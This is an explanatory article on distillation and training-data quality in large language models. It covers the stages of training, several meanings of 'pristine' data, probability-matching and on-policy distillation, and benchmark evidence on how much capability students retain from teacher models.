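# Must frontier AI training data be pristine? Distillation, data quality and the capability gap

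## What do "pristine data" and "distillation" mean?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most of what it can do comes from the data it trained on. The companies with the strongest models spend heavily on filtering web pages, licensing books and paying experts to write worked answers. Other developers avoid part of this work by training on text that the strongest models produce, which is called distillation, and their models have come close to the leaders' scores on many tests. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how capable distillation can make a model, and whether anyone can match the best models without carefully prepared data of their own. Part of the disagreement is about words. "Pristine" has at least five meanings in these arguments and "distillation" has two, so evidence about one meaning may settle very little about another.

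### Tokens, parameters and the order of training

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are usually a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, typically billions of them. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. The unit of training compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about a hundred times as much, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment.

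The leading companies disclose little about how they train their models, so the best worked example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the development of one of the institute's model families, and the data was released along with the models.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web text and a large set of academic PDFs. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than thirty thousand years to read that much, so "clean" at this stage cannot mean that somebody has checked it all. The amount of training text has also grown faster than model size. An older rule held that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of compute,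 but recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, used about 840. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses better and more specialised text. The term is recent and has no settled definition; *OctoThinker* (2025) cites hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. A working definition, from *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), is any phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and examples of instructions, with ordinary pretraining text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen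 code, mathematics and general knowledge. They included some reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. A further short stage taught the models to handle long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats raising data quality as one of the main purposes of mid-training, because noisy text helps the model less and less late in a run. Developers apparently believe that if they can be selective about only a small part of the text, it should be the part the model sees last.

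The last stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3's set of examples contained about 20 billion tokens. The Olmo team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or code, this is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR changes what "data" means, because the developer collects problems and ways to check the answers, while the model writes the solutions.

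According to *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), pretraining teaches general capacities such as language and world knowledge, mid-training adds knowledge of particular domains, and post-training brings out particular behaviour. The larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days came before post-training. Flaws can therefore enter through datasets of very different sizes, and a finding about a few thousand fine-tuning examples need not hold for trillions of tokens of web text.

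### Five meanings of "pristine"

The ideal of pristine data is older than language models. In 2022 the blogger Simon Willison reposted a remark by the pseudonymous commentator roon, who recalled that researchers in an earlier period "were obsessed with cleaning their datasets", but turned to barely filtered scrapes of the internet once scale proved to matter more. Fortune's opinion piece *AI models are choking on junk data* (2026) still defends the older view. It urges developers to "analyze, clean, normalize, and correct" their training data, and blames junk data for OpenAI's decision to close its video app Sora. That closure is weak evidence, because a product can close for many reasons. The four verbs are more useful, because they combine two separate demands.

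In one sense, pristine data is what remains after a developer filters for quality by removing spam, duplicates and garbled pages. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across trillions of tokens and repeated the documents they rated highest more often than the rest. None of these steps involves checking whether a document is true.

The other demand is factual correctness, which is much harder to meet. A quality filter can pass a fluent, well-organised article full of false claims and may reject a correct answer in a badly formatted forum post. A pretraining document that contains an error is one of many on the same subject. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates each example directly, so a wrong worked solution may have more influence.

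People also use "pristine" for text written by humans, as opposed to synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model. Frontier developers do not meet this standard and do not try to. Toloka's *How frontier labs build pre-training datasets* lists synthetic data as a normal ingredient, beside licensed books, code and scientific papers. It also says that specialised human work, such as expert demonstrations and written-out chains of reasoning, has grown faster than any other category over the past 18 months, though Toloka sells this kind of data and has an interest in saying so. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, is better placed to judge. His Interconnects newsletter article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method an AI researcher has for improving models from day to day, but grants that some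 data still needs human input alone.

"Pristine" can also mean free of test questions. Developers measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of these questions are on the web, and when they end up in training data, the data is contaminated. Unlike the other flaws, contamination mainly distorts measurement. Removing the questions does little to improve the model's ability, but it makes the score believable. Contamination can distort research findings as well as marketing claims. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which models with test questions in their mid-training data improved just as much under reinforcement learning with spurious rewards as with real ones. To avoid this, they removed overlaps between their reinforcement learning problems and all the earlier training text.

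Data can also be exclusive. Proprietary data is material that one developer holds and others cannot get, such as a licensed archive, expert answers written to order or the logs of a popular product. It may be dirty, but it matters in an argument about followers because they lack it. The recipe can be exclusive too, since developers keep secret the proportions in which they mix their sources. In *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets*, a 2025 conference talk, Leavitt said that the best curation techniques "remain confined to large organizations with extensive in-house data teams". The talk then presented a pipeline meant to make such techniques more widely available, which suggests that this kind of advantage can be lost, though Leavitt had a product to promote.

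The evidence differs for each of these meanings. To test filtering, researchers train matched models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare them. They can also plant errors in a dataset to measure the harm, swap human text for synthetic text, or write new questions to expose contamination. Exclusivity is harder to test because outsiders cannot train on data they do not have, so they have to infer its value from how close other developers get without it. The answer to "must the data be pristine?" can therefore be yes for one meaning and no for another. Text distilled from a stronger model, for example, can be pristine in only some of these senses. A developer can filter it, check it and remove test questions, but humans did not write it, and any other customer could have requested something similar.

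### Distillation, strictly and loosely

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave "distillation" its technical meaning. The most accurate systems of the time were often either one very large model or many models whose answers were averaged. Both needed too much computation to serve millions of users, so the researchers wanted to transfer what such a system had learned to a small model. The original system is now called the teacher and the small model the student.

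An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than "carrot". The student can learn from these differences, which an ordinary label, "BMW", doesn't contain. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. When the teacher is a language model, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the student is trained to match those probabilities at each step.

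In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. When the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples and then corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

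Some researchers used the word more broadly even then. A thesis from the same year, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), applies it to any transfer of knowledge "from a cumbersome model to a convenient model". Today's common usage is even looser and refers to training one model on text that a stronger one wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs, and accuses three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models without permission. Three US security agencies used nearly the same definition in a September 2026 notice, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*.

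The looser meaning took hold partly because outsiders have no other option. Customers reach most commercial models through an API, which takes in a prompt and returns an answer, and Interconnects points out that these APIs do not expose what the strict method needs. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* also says that distillation proper requires access to the teacher's internals, but adds that a student can learn quite a bit from the teacher's answers to well-chosen questions. Training on generated text alone, without the teacher's probabilities or weights, is output-only distillation. Lu notes that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of its probabilities, so output-only distillation has the same training target as the strict method.

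Distillation in either sense need not involve copying a rival. Large developers routinely distil their own models to get versions that are cheaper to serve. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report says that Google trained the models of Flash size and below, the cheaper part of the range, on the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave to possible next tokens. To save space, Google stored only the highest few probabilities at each token. Google also sells distillation as a service. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, customers with early access can train Gemini 2.5 Flash on both the answers and the reasoning traces of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

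The teacher need not be larger than the student, either. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer pattern in which a developer trains separate specialists in mathematics, code and other domains from the same base model, then distils them into a single student of the same size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V4 model this way, and Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a model "used distillation" unless they also know whose model was the teacher.

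### The frontier and the capability gap

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Outsiders see only part of it, because some laboratories keep internal models that they use to generate training data. Many laboratories behind the frontier release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These releases usually leave out the training data, which Olmo 3 includes, so outsiders cannot check how clean the data was or which model generated it.

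A capability gap is how far a model trails the best one. When the gap is measured in points, its size depends heavily on the benchmark. The final 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trails Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, by about ten points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3). On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, it leads by about seven (78.1 against 70.9). The gap can also be measured in months, as the time between when the best models first reached a given score and when the follower was released with that score. This makes different tests easier to compare, but flaws in the tests still affect the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Lawfare quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 is three to six months behind.

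How long such a gap lasts depends on what followers need to close it. If curated data is indispensable and its owners can keep it to themselves, followers stay behind however much compute they buy. If followers can train on a leader's outputs instead, the lead lasts about as long as it takes to collect those outputs and train on them, and the money the leader spends on expert-written answers also benefits its competitors. Anthropic takes something close to the second view when it warns that rivals can acquire powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

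A White House memorandum of April 2026 took a position in between. It said that foreign developers who distil American models cannot replicate the models' full capabilities but can sell something similar for less, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. In that case, the leading developer keeps the better model but earns less from it, and has less to spend on the next round of data.

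## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

How a developer distils a model depends mostly on how much access the developer has to the teacher model. A developer that has the teacher's weights can read the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer of a commercial API usually gets only finished text and has to train on that text or use the teacher to grade and edit other text.

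### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues used a version with an adjustable setting, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Models normally train at T = 1. Raising T makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order.

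Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and its vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| banana | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training shows the student only that the text continued with "Canberra". The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is −log Q(Canberra), where Q stands for the student's probabilities. Suppose a student scores "Canberra" 4, "Sydney" 0 and "banana" 2. It gives "Canberra" the same probability as the teacher, 0.87, but ranks "banana" above "Sydney". Its loss is about 0.14, the same as the teacher's would be, because the loss ignores how the other tokens are ranked. The next training step even lowers the score of "Sydney" a little, because it lowers the score of every token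 except the right one.

Distillation replaces the single right token with the teacher's probabilities, P, and measures the mismatch as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum is again over every token v, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. For the confused student it is about 0.20, all of it from the swap. Training now raises "Sydney", lowers "banana" by the same amount and leaves "Canberra" unchanged. The student learns from one sentence that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than banana. With ordinary training, it would have to learn this from other texts.

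The temperature matters when the teacher is very confident. Hinton and colleagues describe two handwritten 2s. For the first, a network gives a one-in-a-million chance of a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of a 7, and for the second the figures are reversed. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small hardly affect the loss. Raising the temperature, T, increases their effect. Because a higher temperature shrinks the training signal by a factor of T², the researchers multiply this loss by T² when they combine it with the ordinary one. In the Australian example, the swap then contributes about 0.62 at T = 2, three times as much as at T = 1.

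If the temperature is too high, the student has to match the teacher's scores even for absurd tokens, and those scores may be mostly noise. In the digit experiments, a tiny student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more did about equally well at any temperature above 8. The researchers also got better results when they kept the correct label in the loss with a small weight. A small student cannot match the teacher exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

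Language researchers often keep the temperature at 1. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried 1, 1.5 and 2 for machine translation and found that 1 worked best. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, also use 1, and when they train on real text they give the ordinary loss and the KL divergence equal weight. A higher temperature is probably unnecessary because a sentence usually has several reasonable continuations, so the teacher's probabilities are already fairly soft.

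To match probabilities, the developer must run the teacher over all the training text and store or recompute its probabilities at every position, for a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens. In its simplest form, the method also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle for a company distilling its own large model into a small one. Anyone outside that company can use the method only if the teacher is an open-weight model.

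### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush were trying to shrink translation systems, and they worried that matching probabilities one word at a time missed something. A translator produces whole sentences, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over complete sentences. For a source sentence x, the loss would be

−Σᵧ P(y | x) · log Q(y | x)

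where y runs over every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible sentences of twenty words, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term. They searched for the sentence to which the teacher gave the highest probability, ŷ, and trained the student on −log Q(ŷ | x). That is ordinary next-token training, with the teacher's translation in place of the human one.

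The shortcut produced a student that ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. The researchers admitted that it looks crude, since the chosen sentence accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in their German experiments. It may work partly because the teacher's text is more regular than human text. Kim and Rush point out that a human translation depends partly on who translated it, and a small model gains little from trying to predict those individual choices. If this explanation is right, a model's text can be easier to learn from than the human text it replaces, even when it is no more correct.

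This recipe, called sequence-level distillation, requires only the text the teacher produces. *SODA* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude, which outsiders can reach only through an API.

The restriction varies somewhat by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model wrote, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that option whenever the model's reasoning is switched on, and customers can't switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can on the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that partial probabilities are still available from weaker models. A would-be distiller gets only text from OpenAI's stronger models, usually without the full reasoning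 trace behind it.

A student trained on the teacher's sampled answers needs more text to learn the same thing than one trained by the strict method, which provides the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. If a developer asked the teacher for Australia's capital a hundred times, about 87 answers would be "Canberra", about 12 "Sydney" and one or two "banana". A student trained on all of them would end up near the teacher's probabilities. In a long answer, however, the same context almost never comes up twice, so the student gets only one draw at each position.

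A developer that wants a student to be good at mathematics begins by choosing prompts, which may come from published problem sets, users' questions or a model instructed to write variations. The prompts determine what the student can learn, because the teacher's ability in chemistry won't show up in its answers to algebra problems.

The next step is to sample answers, often several for each prompt. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, sampled five from their teacher for each example in a collection of 939,000 instructions. Multiple samples are most useful when the developer can check them. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run code against tests, and discard whatever fails. If a teacher has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, eight attempts will include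 at least one success about 94% of the time. The remaining answers can therefore be more accurate than the teacher's usual output. But the check lets through correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning, and it removes every problem that the teacher never solves, which may be the ones the student most needs.

Where no exact check exists, a developer can compare the samples with a reference. In an early version of this, Kim and Rush had the teacher produce 35 candidate translations and trained the student on the one closest to a human translation. This kept the teacher's regular style but brought the content closer to what a person had written.

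The last step is to fine-tune the student on the surviving answers. Training adjusts the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability. Lu fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on a public dataset of answers by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. For 400,000 prompts, Lu estimates that generating the answers took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than twice the roughly 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP needed to train the student on them. Anyone who downloads an existing dataset avoids the compute for generating the answers.

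### The teacher as grader, filter and rewriter

A student model can learn from a teacher without imitating its answers. According to Interconnects, most distillation is "rather benign" and uses many tokens from a model to process and refine existing data, putting a lot of computation into a small amount of good training text.

When the teacher works as a filter, it rates documents, and the developer keeps the ones with high ratings. Running a large model over trillions of tokens would cost too much, so a developer can have it rate a sample, train a small classifier to predict those ratings, and run the classifier over the rest. The student then trains on text that people wrote and a model selected. If the teacher instead rewrites a rambling forum thread as a clear question and answer, the student learns from the teacher's wording, but the facts still come from the forum.

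Both uses complicate the idea that clean data and distillation are alternatives. A follower without a large curation team can use a leader's model to help identify good data among web pages that anyone can collect. The resulting dataset would owe its quality to the teacher even if it contained no sentence that the teacher wrote.

The teacher model can also grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and no simple program can calculate one for an essay or a research summary. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a stronger model score each attempt against it. In its accusation against three Chinese developers, Anthropic listed this kind of grading among the uses of Claude that it attributed to DeepSeek, which shows that its notion of distillation covers grades as well as text. According to Interconnects,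 it is extremely unlikely that the scores fed a live reinforcement learning run, because the access was spread over so many accounts, and the activity looks more like a small experiment with rubrics.

A grade carries much less information than an answer. A pass or fail gives the student at most one bit, however long its attempt was, while a thousand-token solution from the teacher can provide a correction at every token. But a grade evaluates the student's own attempt. Recognising a good answer can also be easier than writing one, and when it is, the student may learn to write better answers than the teacher's.

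### The student writes and the teacher scores each token

On-policy distillation is meant to give the student model detailed feedback on its own outputs. The term "on-policy" comes from reinforcement learning and means that a model learns from its own behaviour instead of a fixed set of examples.

On-policy distillation addresses a weakness of both probability matching and text imitation when they use fixed text. During training, the student always predicts the next token of a passage that the teacher or a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own writing. If it has a 1% chance at each token of doing something the teacher never would, the chance that it gets through 500 tokens without doing so is under 1%. After the first such departure, it is working in contexts it never practised, where further errors are more likely. Lu compares training on a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster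 play chess, because the moves are excellent but a beginner rarely reaches those positions.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from robotics in which a learner acts, an expert labels what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on those labels. In the paper's version, the student model writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, mistakes included. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The text used for training improves as the student does.

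Their general formula, generalized knowledge distillation or GKD, is a mixture:

loss = (1 − λ) · (mismatch on fixed text) + λ · (mismatch on the student's own text)

With λ = 0 and the KL divergence as the measure of mismatch, the method is the probability matching that Hinton and colleagues introduced, and with λ = 1 it is fully on-policy. It assumes a student that can already write passable answers, since the teacher's probabilities are of little use when the student writes gibberish, so Agarwal and colleagues first fine-tuned their students in the ordinary way.

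They also left open how to measure the mismatch, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual form, forward KL or KL(P ‖ Q), averages over the teacher's probabilities and heavily penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher gives a high probability. Reverse KL, or KL(Q ‖ P), averages over the student's probabilities and penalizes the student for producing outputs the teacher gives a low probability.

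Minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL can lead to different students. Suppose a teacher gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three tokens, and the middle one is a blunder. A small student may be unable to reproduce this pattern and have to either spread its probability evenly over all three tokens or concentrate it on the first (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Forward KL is lower for the even spread (0.32, against 1.24), so minimising it gives a student that blunders a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student (0.58, against 0.68), which has less variety but rarely blunders. In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

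Lu uses the reverse KL. For text that the student itself has sampled, it reduces to a simple sum over the tokens xₜ:

loss = average over the student's answers of Σₜ [log Q(xₜ | text so far) − log P(xₜ | text so far)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the loss. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the token lowers the loss by about 0.2. The teacher only has to process the student's finished text once, which takes far less compute than generating its own answer. The developer can feed the per-token scores into existing reinforcement learning software as rewards.

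In one of Lu's examples, a question describes someone putting ice cubes into a frying pan and asks how many remain after a while. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong because it didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final number, which was predictable from the preceding text. A pass-or-fail reward would have marked the whole attempt as bad without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

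### What it costs compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known figures come from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Lu cites. The Qwen team began with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on text written by its teacher. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour on a single AI processor). On-policy distillation, starting from the same student, raised it to 74.4% and used 1,800 GPU hours.

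Lu, who works at Thinking Machines Lab, tried to reproduce the effect on Tinker, the company's training service. A similar student started at 60% and reached 70% after about 150 training steps. Lu estimates that reaching the same score by fine-tuning on more teacher text would cost 9 to 30 times as much, depending on whether that text already exists or the developer has to generate it. Lu did not run this longer fine-tuning, but extended the trend from 400,000 prompts to an estimated two million. The cost figures also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although Lu used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 because it worked slightly better.

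A third experiment gives the cleanest comparison with reinforcement learning. Lu trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Since distillation also works with shorter answers and smaller batches, Lu estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. Distillation also needs little data. In another run, a student came close to its teacher's competition score after training on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem.

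These savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Lu's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on search, trying many strategies and discarding most of them, while a student can copy the final strategy directly. The 50-to-100-fold figure therefore describes how much less compute it takes to copy a discovery than to make it, and a follower can benefit only after someone has done the search.

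### When a better teacher does not help

The ratios come from cases where on-policy distillation worked, but it can fail completely. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one small student with two different teachers. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. One teacher was the same model after additional reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same distillation effort, and it scored slightly higher in mathematics. Training with the small teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between that teacher and the student, while training with the larger one produced no improvement.

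The researchers then reversed the roles, making the small model that had been through reinforcement learning the student and its 7-billion-parameter sibling the teacher. Although the teacher scored higher, the student fell back to roughly where it had been before the reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which models can teach which. The teacher needs some ability that the student's training did not already include, and the two models need to reason in similar ways. A larger sibling trained on the same data may score higher because it learned that data better, in which case it has little new to teach.

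That account fits the results, but it does not explain why training could not use the unsuccessful teacher's scores, which separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's did. Li and colleagues suggest that the corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out, though they say they have not tested this directly.

When the two models' styles of reasoning differ too much, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation can help. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers, and their student did much better than one that went straight to the on-policy stage. Imitating the teacher's text brings the student close enough to the teacher for the finer corrections of on-policy distillation to work.

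Length is a harder problem, because the method relies on the teacher giving sensible probabilities partway through the student's text, and that text becomes more unusual for the teacher as it gets longer. Li and colleagues had the teacher take over the student's solutions at various points. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. Training worked best when they capped answers at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and it became unstable at 10,000 and above. This limits the method's usefulness for agents, which may work on a task for hours and produce far more text.

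### On-policy training through a text-only API

On-policy distillation needs very little information from the teacher. Li and colleagues found that using only the teacher's probability for the token the student had written worked about as well as using its probabilities for up to 64 candidate tokens at each position. But commercial APIs generally don't provide even that one probability. OpenAI's documented log-probability option covers tokens that its own model generated, whereas the student's text is supplied by the customer. Developers can use the method with their own models or with open-weight teachers, and Li and colleagues report that the makers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it in post-training.

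Several recent papers look for substitutes for the teacher's probabilities that need only its text. In one approach, which *SODA* summarises, a separate model called a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student trains to raise its own score. The developer then has to train the discriminator as well as the student. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a rubric-based version, in which the student writes a group of answers and gets feedback based on the teacher's answers to the same prompt. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's attempt and writes a diagnosis with corrections. The student also has to produce new answers without help, and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong.

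A follower may not lose much by having only text. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on their full collection of instructions, GKD averaged 51.5 points over five benchmarks, and training on text sampled from the teacher averaged 50.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the collection's own answers, without a teacher, averaged 51.6. The teacher had learned from the same collection. Switching to a stronger teacher with broader training added about four points, far more than any change of method did.

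## How much capability passes from teacher to student?

Distillation can improve a student and still leave it far behind its teacher. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter student scored about 51 points with every method, while its 70-billion-parameter teacher averaged 66.4. The gap was about 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only about 10 on InFoBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Other experiments also found that some abilities transfer better than others, and the first well-known ones suggested that students learned very little from their teachers except style.

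### The doubts of 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT answers that were already public, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

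On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it imitated ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did not improve results on this test or on tests of coding and general knowledge, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The base model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one. After training, it did so in 81%, about as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's explanation of a reinforcement learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong, and a crowd worker without the relevant training could easily miss the errors.

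A narrower experiment in the same paper went much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of the gain may come from learning the format, since the test requires answers of a few words and the students had learned to chat from the public conversations. Still, a student could evidently learn a specific skill from a teacher when the data concentrated on it.

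The researchers argued that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much text mainly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating other models, but acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data. Their student models also had no long reasoning traces to learn from, because ChatGPT did not yet produce them.

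### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. These students got no reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores for the teacher, four of the Qwen students and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write long traces.

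| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The teacher has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The largest student in the table kept about nine tenths of its AIME score. As a control, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH and 55.0 on GPQA. Imitating R1 beat reinforcement learning without a teacher by about 26 points on AIME, but by only about 7 on GPQA and 3 on MATH.

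The traces account for only part of the change since 2023. Base models had also improved a great deal in two years, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and there was far more data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest imitation set of 2023.

### Why the loss depends on the test

The best models score near the maximum on MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4o already solved three quarters of it without long reasoning traces, so even a weak student can look close to its teacher on this test.

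AIME problems need longer solutions, where small differences in reliability add up. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and a student 98%. Over 20 steps, the teacher finishes without an error 82% of the time and the student 67%. Over 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 13%. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so this overstates the effect, but DeepSeek's results fit the idea. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and its most common answer was scored, its score rose from 55.5 to 83.3. R1 scored 86.7 with majority voting, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam. The student could apparently solve nearly every problem its teacher could, but much less reliably.

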